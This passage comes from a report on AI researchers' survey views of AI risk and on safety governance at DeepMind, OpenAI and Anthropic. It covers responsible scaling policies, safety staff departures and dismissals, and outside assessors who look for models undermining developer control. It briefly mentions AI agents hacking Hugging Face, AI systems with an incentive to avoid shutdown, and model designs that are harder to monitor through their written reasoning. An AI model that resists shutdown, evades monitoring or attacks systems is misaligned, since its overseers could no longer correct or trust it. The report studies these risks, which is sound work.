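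Dated private records would be the best evidence for deciding between these explanations. If emails and forecasts from before November 2022 show that many signatories were already worried, they were probably waiting for others to speak out with them. If their forecasts changed only after ChatGPT, surprise is the better explanation. To test the effect of employers, someone could compare company and university researchers who have similar forecasts, and follow those who move between the two. If Bengio's account of bias is right, people with long careers in the field will change their minds later than newcomers given the same evidence.

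The safety-in-numbers explanation is the easiest to test directly. The organisers of the next open letter could randomly choose half of the people they invite and show them who has already signed, then ask the other half to decide without seeing the names. If many more people in the first half sign, researchers are responding to each other as well as to the evidence about AI.

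## What do surveys and interviews show about researchers who are rarely quoted?

More than 165,000 people wrote or co-wrote AI papers posted on one large online archive between January 2020 and February 2024, and the public has heard from very few of them. Several groups have studied what the others think. In a 2024 survey, about 3 per cent of researchers named existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, as their greatest worry. In a 2023 survey, half of respondents put the chance of such an outcome at 5 per cent or more. Both results can be right, despite seeming to clash, because the researchers were answering different questions. The same studies also contain some evidence about what researchers think they owe the public.

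### The University College London survey

In June and July 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) emailed 99,516 authors from the archive. They offered no payment and wrote only in English. Their reported response rate of 7.6 per cent matches the 7,595 people who began the survey. Of those, 5,318 finished it, and the final analysis covers 4,260, about 4 per cent of those emailed. More than three quarters worked in universities or research organisations, 81 per cent were men, and a quarter of those who named a country worked in the United States. The group included people who build AI, scientists who apply it in other fields, and social scientists who study it.

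According to Tech Brew (2025), 54 per cent of the researchers surveyed said AI had more benefits than risks, 33 per cent said the two were about equal, and 9 per cent said the risks were greater. When they chose harms from a list, 77 per cent picked misinformation, 65 per cent the use of personal data without consent, and 59 per cent cybercrime. The British public picked the same top three in an official survey the year before.

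The researchers also asked an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and received 3,718 answers. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam describes sorting them by hand and giving each up to three labels. The most common labels were malicious use (10.6 per cent), misuse (9.9 per cent), misinformation (8.8 per cent) and jobs (7.1 per cent). About 126 people (3.4 per cent) mentioned existential risk.

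The 3 per cent figure depends on how the coders divided answers between labels. Another 4 per cent of answers were about "alignment and control", which means getting AI systems to do what people want. Smaller groups covered advanced AI (2 per cent), unspecified safety fears (1.6 per cent) and human disempowerment (1 per cent). Coders might have used any of these labels for someone who feared losing control of a very capable machine, as Hinton and Bengio do. All five labels add up to 12 per cent, but the true total must be lower, because some answers carry two labels and some people who mentioned advanced AI may not have had a catastrophe in mind. Karanam accepts that the 3 per cent figure "doesn't tell the full story", partly because of how the answers were labelled.

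The people who answered may also differ from the great majority who did not. But those who worry most about extinction would still be a small minority if they were half as likely as everyone else to respond, or twice as likely. Their true share would be about 6.6 per cent in the first case and about 1.7 per cent in the second.

### Who should answer for the harm?

Nearly a quarter of the worries were about what users do with AI, and O'Donovan and colleagues find "some evidence" of a division of moral labour in them. They contrast these with worries about the technology itself or the people behind it, such as hype, poor performance, concentrated power, opaque models, the profit motive and the origin of training data.

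The contrast is less sharp than it sounds, because the two groups are fairly similar in size. The labels in the second group add up to about 21 per cent, before allowing for overlaps. Karanam also noticed that few people who wrote about misuse described a particular case, so it is hard to tell whom they had in mind.

The other result suggests the opposite. Two thirds agreed that "the people who create AI systems should be held responsible" for the effects, which surprised the UCL team. But a university researcher could agree without accepting any duty of her own. She might take "the people who create AI systems" to mean the engineers and executives at a few large companies, and most respondents did not work for a company. She might take "held responsible" to mean that a company should pay compensation when its product hurts someone, as a carmaker does. Douglas's weaker version of the division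 of moral labour excuses individual scientists only if some other body takes charge, and a researcher who wants companies to be liable may be reasoning the same way.

Questions about who should take part in decisions provide better evidence for the division. *Visions, values, voices* (2025), a summary of the same survey by the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, reports that researchers wanted the public involved "downstream, not upstream", meaning in how people use AI more than in what researchers build. They also tended to assume that the public lacks knowledge. Most of them thought that the technology industry had too big a role in setting research priorities. These answers suggest that many researchers would like scientists to choose the direction of research, with less say for companies and not much for the public, which is the kind of boundary work Gieryn described.

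The researchers surveyed did accept limits on their own training data. Only a quarter thought companies should be free to train models on any publicly available text or images. Explicit permission from the original creators was favoured by 47 per cent of academics and 43 per cent of researchers in industry, although requiring it would make much of their own field's work slower and more expensive.

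### Weapons, publication and regulation

In 2019, Zhang and colleagues had asked more directly about researchers' conduct. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, they wrote to 2,652 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, another large machine-learning conference, and 524 took part. The respondents overwhelmingly opposed researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, but objected much less to other military projects and least to logistics software. Google made a similar distinction between weapons and other military work after Project Maven.

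Researchers surveyed in 2019 placed the most trust in international and scientific organisations to manage AI in the public interest. They had moderate trust in most Western technology companies and little in national militaries, Chinese technology companies or Facebook. A strong majority wanted machine-learning institutions to review research before publication. Other researchers would do the reviewing, so those who favoured it were asking their own profession to do more to prevent harm.

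The best figures on attitudes to AI regulation come from the Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025). Pew surveyed 1,013 experts in the United States between August and October 2024, and 5,410 American adults that August. It found the experts among authors and speakers at 21 conferences, including some on business, policy and ethics. Fifty-six per cent of experts expected AI to be good for the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17 per cent of the public. But 56 per cent of experts, and about six in ten of the public, were more worried that the government would regulate AI too little than that it would go too far.

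This suggests that the profession does not want politicians to leave it alone. It does not show what rules the experts would support, and 53 per cent of them had little confidence that the government would regulate AI well. Sixty per cent of experts at universities had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39 per cent of those at private companies. Thirty-six per cent of the women expected AI to be good for the country, compared with 63 per cent of the men. Pew could not weight the expert sample to match the field because nobody knows the field's exact make-up. A sample with more women or more academics would have given gloomier totals.

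AAAI members answered a survey for a report on the future of the field that a panel prepared between summer 2024 and spring 2025. AAAI (2025) counted 475 responses, about a fifth of them from students. Two thirds of respondents were academics and 53 per cent were in North America, according to The Decoder. When they had to choose, 77 per cent preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit to pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI) directly. AGI has no agreed definition, but usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The wording of the choice weakens the result, because few people would say they wanted an unacceptable balance, and a company trying to build AGI would say it wants both AGI and an acceptable balance.

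### What researchers expect of themselves

Interviewers can ask people for their reasons, which questionnaires seldom capture. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 machine-learning researchers, 92 of them chosen from those who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML. Gates presented them with the arguments that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended and that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being switched off. The researchers were divided on both.

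Some interviewees raised technical objections, saying that developers would catch the faults in testing or would not give a machine such a goal. Many believed that companies, governments or society in general were already dealing with the problem or soon would be. Of 55 people who discussed whether they might work on alignment themselves, 13 were potentially interested. The rest said that they had other skills and priorities, or that it was not their problem to address.

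Here the researchers describe the division of moral labour in their own words, though they were applying it to safety research as well as to policy. The attitude is reasonable for a specialist in, say, medical imaging, as long as other people are doing the work, but Gates's team thought that many interviewees overestimated how many people were doing it. Gates was less likely to ask about alignment work when an interviewee had already rejected the arguments, so the share of interested researchers across the field is probably lower than 13 out of 55.

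About half the interviewees said five or six months later that the conversation had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15 per cent said they had done something new at work because of it. They may have been polite, since they were answering the people who had interviewed them. Even so, the gap between the two figures suggests that it is easier to change researchers' beliefs than what they do.

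For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors, and 111 responded. Two thirds of the respondents were academics and about a tenth worked on AI safety. Seventy-eight per cent agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks" (the paper's main text gives 77 per cent). Agreement was strongest among the safety researchers, but academics and people in industry also agreed on average.

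Yet 43 per cent of the respondents agreed that such risks "are generally overstated". The two figures add up to about 120 per cent, so at least a fifth of the sample must have agreed with both statements. These views are compatible, just as a pilot can think that passengers exaggerate the danger of flying and still believe that pilots should take crashes seriously. But the 78 per cent includes people who want very different amounts of effort, and being concerned does not commit anyone to a particular action.

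Field suspects that many sceptics are unfamiliar with safety research. Only 21 per cent of his respondents knew at least fairly well the term "instrumental convergence", the idea that machines with quite different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. People who knew the term were less likely to say that the risks were overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in answers. The causation could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to learn the vocabulary.

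Two further results count against the explanation. Reading a short passage chosen at random, in some cases Stuart Russell's summary of the problem, made no clear difference to respondents' opinions. Familiarity with the term had almost no relation (0.09) to whether they thought researchers should be concerned. Respondents who knew the arguments tended to differ from the others in how they expected machines to behave, but hardly at all in what they thought researchers were obliged to do. With 111 respondents, of whom 87 reached the last part, the survey could have missed a modest effect.

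### Why 3 per cent and 5 per cent can both be right

The higher figure comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that studies the future of AI. In October 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues, offered them $50 each, and received 2,778 responses. Grace and colleagues report that AI Impacts randomly assigned each person one of three versions of the main question on extinction. All three asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 per cent for the version about future AI advances in general, 10 per cent for the one about people's inability to control advanced AI, and 5 per cent for the one about AI advances within the next 100 years.

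O'Donovan's team asked people to name the one thing that worried them most, so a low score for a risk shows that few people put it first, but not how many dismiss it. If 100 researchers all ranked extinction second, behind misinformation, job losses or crime, none of them would name it, even though all of them might think it quite likely.

A researcher who puts the chance of human extinction at 5 per cent could still honestly say that misinformation worries her most. By her own estimate extinction is unlikely, and it may be decades away if it comes at all, while she sees fabricated videos every week and is certain that they do harm.

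The AI Impacts survey shows that researchers combined these views. When Grace and colleagues asked how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, 86 per cent of respondents chose "substantial" or "extreme" for the spread of false information, 79 per cent for the manipulation of public opinion, and 73 per cent for authoritarian rulers using AI to control people. A catastrophe caused by a powerful system with badly set goals ranked lower. As a group, the researchers gave a median estimate of 5 per cent for extinction but were more concerned about misinformation, much like the UCL respondents.

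The same effect appears in answers about regulation. Only 4 per cent of the UCL answers named regulation as the biggest worry, including those from people who feared too much of it. Yet more than half of Pew's experts worried that there would be too little. Quoting only the 4 per cent figure could make researchers look indifferent to regulation.

The two answers about extinction are still in tension. Five per cent of eight billion people is 400 million, so someone who ranked dangers by expected deaths would put a 5 per cent risk of extinction ahead of almost anything else. Most researchers evidently do not rank their worries that way. Perhaps they give more weight to harms they can see or to ones they know how to reduce, or perhaps they are so unsure of the 5 per cent estimate that it has little influence on their day-to-day thinking.

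Other surveys also found researchers who saw both large risks and large benefits. O'Donovan and colleagues report that Bao and colleagues classed 41 per cent of the 2,352 AI scientists they surveyed as ambivalent in this sense, about twice the share among the public. In 2022, 36 per cent of researchers in computational linguistics agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. This share was much higher than the 3 per cent for "most worrying" because "plausible" sets a lower bar.

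### The dispute over AI Impacts' questions

Some researchers think AI Impacts got its survey result by asking leading questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, declined to take part after reading the questions. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them took a "doomer" perspective and that some required people to assume machines will one day outperform humans at every task. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the questions invited "baseless speculation about human extinction" without describing how it might happen. Others pointed out that AI Impacts had received money from backers of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and treats AI as a major threat to humanity.

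Katja Grace, who leads the survey, answers these objections at length in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", so most recipients did not know that a question about extinction was coming. Of those who answered anything, 95 per cent reached the end, so few can have quit in disgust. Half the respondents considered everyday risks such as misinformation before they saw any mention of extinction. As for the funders, she says that money for such work has been easy to find, and that she spent much of it on paying respondents in order to reduce bias.

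Dietterich's point about assumptions is right for one question, which asked people to suppose that such machines exist and say how good or bad the results would be. The median answer for "extremely bad" outcomes was 5 per cent. But the three versions of the extinction question contained no such assumption and produced similar answers.

Grace's best reply to the suspicion that activists inflated the result is the median among respondents who had given "very little" or "a little" thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. It was also 5 per cent, but it should have been lower if activists had raised the overall figure by responding in large numbers.

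One description of "very little" thought was "I can't remember thinking about this", and a probability from someone who fits that description is not a considered forecast. Dietterich similarly complained that few respondents were carefully analyzing risk. People who have no firm view may pick a small round number because it sounds cautious.

Round numbers can make the answers look more inconsistent than they are. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI might cause extinction, so extinction from loss of control cannot be more likely than extinction from AI overall. Yet the median estimate was 10 per cent for loss of control and 5 per cent for AI advances in general. The share of people who gave at least 10 per cent was 51 per cent for loss of control and 47 per cent for AI advances in general, a gap that chance could explain. Because so many people choose either 5 or 10 per cent, this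 small difference was enough to double the median.

A more serious problem is how people express small probabilities. In another 2023 survey, by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5 per cent when people answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and were given examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) points out that the second figure is 750,000 times lower. AI Impacts replies that nobody seems to have repeated the experiment, and that someone who really meant a tiny number would more naturally write 0 or 1 than 5. Its own respondents who had thought a lot about the subject also gave estimates similar to or somewhat higher than those of the rest. These are fair points,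 but AI Impacts could settle the matter by giving the "1 in X" version to a random part of its next sample.

Margaret Mitchell, of the company Hugging Face, objected that the survey's choice of venues left out the main conferences on AI ethics. She also guessed that busy senior people would ignore the email, as she had. Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to estimates of extremely bad outcomes. They have no similar finding for researchers who publish at the ethics conferences, who might well have put more emphasis on discrimination and privacy.

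The two survey teams also criticise each other. The UCL team thinks that AI Impacts wrongly treats researchers as having privileged knowledge of the future. Grace replies that policy always relies on somebody's guesses, and that researchers' guesses are worth hearing even though they are unreliable. She adds that her survey had a response rate of 15 per cent, against UCL's 4 per cent, and that the UCL team left a fifth of the completed surveys out of its analysis. AI Impacts has the better case on method, because it paid people, hid the topic and checked who had not responded. But O'Donovan's open question has an advantage unrelated to response rate, because it let people raise extinction themselves, and few did.

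Grace makes the modest claim that some people who work in AI worry about extinction, contrary to what people used to say, and her survey results support it. She concedes that respondents may have had in mind disasters short of extinction, so a headline that reports a 5 per cent "risk of extinction" goes further than the question did.

### What has changed since 2016?

AI Impacts has asked nearly identical questions in several years, which makes its surveys the best evidence of change. Grace and colleagues give these results:

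| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Want society to give AI safety research a higher priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |
| Median chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Median chance of an extremely good long-run outcome | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Year by which machines have an even chance of outperforming people at every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |

Support for safety research rose by 19 points between 2016 and 2022. Only 167 people answered the question in 2016 and 263 in 2022, but the rise is too large to be due to chance. The 2022 survey closed in early August, nearly four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Zhang and colleagues had already found a strong majority in favour in 2019. Most of the field's change of mind about safety research therefore came before the public warnings of 2023 and cannot have been caused by them.

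The percentages may understate the change. Respondents were comparing the priority they wanted for safety research with the priority it had at the time, which was higher in 2023 than in 2016. A researcher who answered "more" in both years would have been asking for a much higher priority in 2023.

After ChatGPT, researchers expected very capable machines 13 years sooner than before. Bengio also shortened his forecast, but unlike him, the researchers did not become more pessimistic. The share who gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome fell from 48 per cent in 2022 to 38 per cent in 2023. AI Impacts added four venues to the 2023 survey, but says that researchers from the old and new venues held similar opinions. Shorter forecasts seem to have alarmed some prominent researchers but not the average one.

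Researchers were also divided about the speed of AI progress. In 2023, 35 per cent said slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 39 per cent said faster progress would. The UCL respondents who thought AGI was inevitable were more likely than the others to want AI developed as quickly as possible, and to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5 per cent against 1 per cent).

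Comparing different teams' surveys is a much less reliable way to measure changes in concern. When Zhang and colleagues used the AI Impacts question in 2019, the median probability given for an extremely bad outcome was 2 per cent, lower than AI Impacts found before or after. The difference may be due more to who answered than to any fall and recovery in concern. In February 2026, 59 leading figures in AI safety who were going to a summit on existential risk gave a median probability of 25 per cent for extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. That is five times the usual AI Impacts figure, but the organisers had invited these people because they work on the problem.

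The available answers from ordinary researchers are old. The UCL and Pew teams finished their fieldwork in 2024, and AI Impacts had not published its 2024 results when Grace wrote her defence in 2025. In the AAAI survey, 76 per cent thought scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI, but they were judging the methods of 2024 and early 2025. All the respondents answered before AI agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

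The samples also include few people from the companies that build the most capable models. Only 19 per cent of AAAI's respondents and 16 per cent of Field's worked in industry, most of them probably at other companies. O'Donovan and colleagues expect researchers at the leading companies to become harder to reach as companies take over more of the research and keep more of it secret. Yet these researchers can most easily turn a belief about their role into a rule, because they can argue with the people who decide what their company builds and releases.

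## How did researchers' views change the culture and rules of AI companies?

The founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all expected AI to become dangerous as it became more capable, and decided to build it themselves. They gave their companies unusual aims and legal structures, and later published rules for their models. Some employees thought the rules were too weak or were ignored by managers. When they said so, they learned how much criticism the companies would accept.

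### Founding aims

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, hoping to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. The following year, Legg told an interviewer that he considered AI the greatest risk of the century. When Google bought the company in 2014, it accepted the founders' terms on military work and an ethics board, but it never disclosed who was on the board. DeepMind then spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure. Google ended the talks in 2021 and merged DeepMind with Google Brain in 2023.

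OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit, partly because its founders did not want Google to control the most powerful AI. They promised to benefit humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In a 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if another careful project came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it. Large models soon cost more than donors would give, so in 2019 OpenAI set up a company under the non-profit's control and capped investors' profits. It dropped the cap in 2025, when it turned the company into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit firm whose directors must weigh a public purpose against shareholders' returns. The non-profit kept about a quarter of the shares and the right to appoint the board.

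Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021 as a public benefit corporation. They later gave the power to choose most of its directors to a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalls that he joined the field in 2014 to speed up medical research and then faced the "haunting question of whether to work in the field at all". He decided that the danger was not a fixed probability, because developers could make it much larger or smaller by what they chose to do. For example, whether someone can use a model to make a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and how well it tests them.

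Amodei's argument conflicts with the division of moral labour because it makes the builder partly responsible for what users do. It is a good reason to replace a careless company with a careful one, but a weaker reason to add another company to the race, which is what usually happened. Worry about Google helped lead to the founding of OpenAI, and worry about OpenAI helped lead to the founding of Anthropic. In 2024 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, left to found another company. Competition among such companies later became a reason for relaxing their own rules.

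### How a safety framework works

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. The first version of Anthropic's policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards each required, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, an AI governance research centre. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The scheme resembles the one biologists agreed on at Asilomar in 1975, which set stronger barriers for more hazardous experiments.

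The release of the model Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 shows how the policy worked in practice. A model crossed one of the policy's thresholds if it could significantly help someone with only basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make a biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapon.

Anthropic tested for this ability in several ways. Biology experts questioned the model, and in one trial, people planned how to acquire a biological weapon, some with the model's help and some with only the internet. Those with the model did much better. Anthropic could no longer rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, though it did not conclude that it had.

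That was enough to require the next set of safeguards under the policy. Anthropic added filters to detect requests about such weapons and block the answers, and it tightened security to make the model harder to steal.

The chief executive and the "responsible scaling officer", one of Anthropic's co-founders, made the final decision. They had to inform the board and the trust, but did not need approval from anyone outside the company. The people who set the threshold, ran the tests and judged the results therefore all worked for or answered to the firm that wanted to sell the model. Still, they chose the more expensive option in this case.

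### How Anthropic's framework changed

Anthropic issued nine versions of the policy in less than three years, the last five between February and July 2026.

| Version | In force from | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Sets levels of capability, safeguards for each level and a promise to pause |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Defines dangerous abilities separately from the safeguards they require |
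| 2.1 | March 2025 | Adds a second weapons threshold and splits the one for AI research in two |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Narrows the security rule to exclude sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Replaces the fixed promise to pause with safety goals, risk reports and outside review |
| 3.1 to 3.4 | By July 2026 | Changes the thresholds for AI research and for weapons, and the rules for risk reports |

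Version 2.2 took effect eight days before Anthropic released Opus 4. The earlier, stricter wording was about to require the company to protect the model from a wider range of its own employees. The change may still have been sensible, because an engineer who works on a model every day is very hard to stop.

Version 3.0 made a much bigger change. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the whole industry should do from what Anthropic will do by itself, and includes an appendix of commitments that relate to competitors. The company argued that if one careful developer stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace of development. Anthropic had warned in earlier versions that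 it might drop key commitments for this reason, though many readers had taken the promise to pause as binding.

OpenAI had already made a similar change in April 2025, when it wrote into its framework that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more open and accountable. This is partly right. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) explains step by step why the company thinks its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and includes a section on the argument's limitations. The first version of the policy had required nothing as detailed. An honest account of what a company will do is also more useful than a promise it expects to break. But the promise to pause mattered most in a close race, when stopping would be expensive,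 and Anthropic withdrew it during such a race.

Events in November 2026 show how the looser policy works. A company reaches one of the policy's thresholds when help from AI doubles the speed at which AI improves. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November, in a filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic said it had met this threshold. It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The statements are compatible because the earlier one was about a single model and the later one was about where the research is heading. Anthropic had revised the definition of this threshold earlier in the year, so it is hard to say what the same finding would have required under the older rules.

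According to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026), Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could catch up. The pause costs the company sales and keeps stronger models away from people who might misuse them. It is narrower than the original promise, which covered development as well as deployment. In August, Anthropic had judged that a misaligned model was more likely to cause a catastrophe through use inside the company than through use by customers. Pausing general release does not by itself reduce that internal risk.

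### The 2024 departures from OpenAI

In November 2023, OpenAI's non-profit board used its power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with the directors. *OpenAI’s week of chaos has reopened a festering wound* (Goldman, 2024) describes how hundreds of employees and managers threatened to leave unless he returned. He was back within days, after pressure from investors as well as staff (Fortune, 2024). Belfield had argued that employees who are hard to replace could restrain a company. OpenAI's employees used that same power to restore its chief executive, and many of them owned shares whose value depended on the outcome.

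OpenAI's relations with its safety staff got worse over the next few months. In July 2023 the company had set up a "Superalignment" team to find ways to control machines cleverer than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power secured by then. In spring 2024 it fired team member Leopold Aschenbrenner and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking confidential information, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner later said that he had only shared a planning document with outside researchers for comment, and that he had angered managers by warning the board about poor security.

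Sutskever and Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in May, and OpenAI disbanded it. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. He moved to Anthropic, as did OpenAI co-founder John Schulman. Fortune (2024) reported that by August, about half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left within a few months.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI and resigned that spring, gave the fullest explanation of the departures. He told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI was "fairly close" to AGI but not ready for it. He described a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research about the risks, and said the communications and lobbying departments had growing influence over what staff could publish. His doubts began before the board crisis, but he thought the crisis confirmed them, because three directors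 who cared about AGI safety lost their seats. Kokotajlo could not speak for everyone who left, and some may have gone for better pay or a new project, but Leike's statement strongly suggests that safety concerns played a part in the departures.

In May 2024, the news site Vox revealed one reason so few former OpenAI employees had complained in public. OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Former employees' silence was therefore very weak evidence of whether they were content. Kokotajlo refused to make the promise, although he expected to lose most of his family's wealth. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the clause. OpenAI then told former employees that it would not take their shares and released most of them from the promise.

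### The "right to warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 people published the letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven were current or former employees of OpenAI and two had worked at Google DeepMind. Hinton, Bengio and Russell endorsed it. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #8*, described it as a call for employees to have some way to act if companies endanger safety. The signatories pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report crimes, while many of the risks that worried them were legal. They made four requests of every frontier AI company.

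They first asked companies not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and not to punish critics by taking away money they had earned. OpenAI had largely conceded this in May. Anthropic admitted in July that some of its severance agreements had contained such terms, and said it would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns. It added a similar promise to its safety framework in October. Google seems to have done less, judging by the lifelong ban on criticism that Sofia Liguori described when she left DeepMind.

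The second request was for an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline. Anthropic set up a channel for staff to report breaches of its framework, and now publishes a policy against retaliation alongside the framework. Both companies gave staff a route to company managers or directors but not to an independent organisation, which was the part of the request that would have helped an employee who distrusted the board.

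The signatories also wanted a culture of open criticism, in which employees could speak publicly about risks as long as they protected trade secrets. OpenAI said it welcomed rigorous debate. A promise about culture is hard to check, but employees did speak up. In July 2026, for example, 394 people at OpenAI signed a public petition on pacing AI development.

The last and most radical request was that companies not retaliate against employees who made confidential information about risks public after other channels had failed. The signatories accepted that staff should first try an adequate internal process, if one existed. There is no public sign that any frontier company agreed. Under such a rule, each employee could decide when the other channels had failed, and someone who judged badly could expose information that helped criminals or competitors. The companies' refusal is understandable,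 but it leaves employees with evidence of danger to rely on the company's own process or on the law, which by 2026 gave whistleblowers some protection in California.

### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three people who worked on safety: the researchers Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, and Jasmine Wang, who managed safety programmes. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face hack in July. OpenAI had also asked METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI models, to investigate the incident, and Korbak was METR's technical contact.

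OpenAI said that day that an investigation had confirmed the three researchers "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). A week later the three published a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, and OpenAI responded the next morning. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, quoted the company describing a "breach of trust". OpenAI said the researchers had violated clear policies, that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", and that its work needed a high degree of trust. The company did not say what information they had mishandled.

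In their letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny dealing with outsiders in ways their jobs did not allow, or leaking material for a September article in *The Information* about a new model design that would be harder to monitor. They write that the article damaged their own efforts to get several companies to agree on limits to such designs. Developers can often catch a model planning something harmful by reading the reasoning it writes out before it answers, and the three fear that future models will make this impossible.

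Korbak and Wang said they were given different reasons for their dismissal. Korbak said the head of safety told him, but not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Wang said OpenAI told her it was because she had read an executive's email. She said the company had given her access for recruiting, that she had asked IT to remove it, and that she reported the mistake within minutes of opening a sensitive message. Balesni said he believed the three had lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

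OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not connect the dismissals with METR or the Hugging Face investigation. The two sides differ most on whether the rules were clear. OpenAI said its policies were clear, while the three researchers wrote that policies for the investigation "were being developed in real time" and that Korbak had tried to follow them as they stood. They added that Balesni had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Someone could honestly believe that a conversation was part of the job and still break a rule about what to disclose in it. Outsiders could not judge unless OpenAI published the rules and the details of the alleged breaches.

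Later in October, Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reported that OpenAI suspected the three of passing on model designs in chats on the messaging app Signal. The dismissals came soon after police arrested another OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room, which may help explain the company's worry about leaks. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the safety group Redwood Research. The researchers could have used that setting to hide a leak, or out of ordinary caution about privacy. They say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company.

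Twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives wrote to Altman on 29 October. They asked what the researchers had shared and with whom, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. They wanted answers by 13 November and a promise not to dismiss employees who share safety information.

### Outside assessors at OpenAI

The three researchers had also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR, but on 16 November it announced agreements with METR and three other groups, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Staff from all four groups would work inside the company as "embedded assessors". The dispute then shifted to how much the assessors could see.

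In September, Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Ten days later, OpenAI published its principles for outside assessment, which gave it time to fix a problem before assessors published it, according to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026). In November, the company announced that METR could examine its largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results, and set its own priorities within that run. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who would spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine their developers' control.

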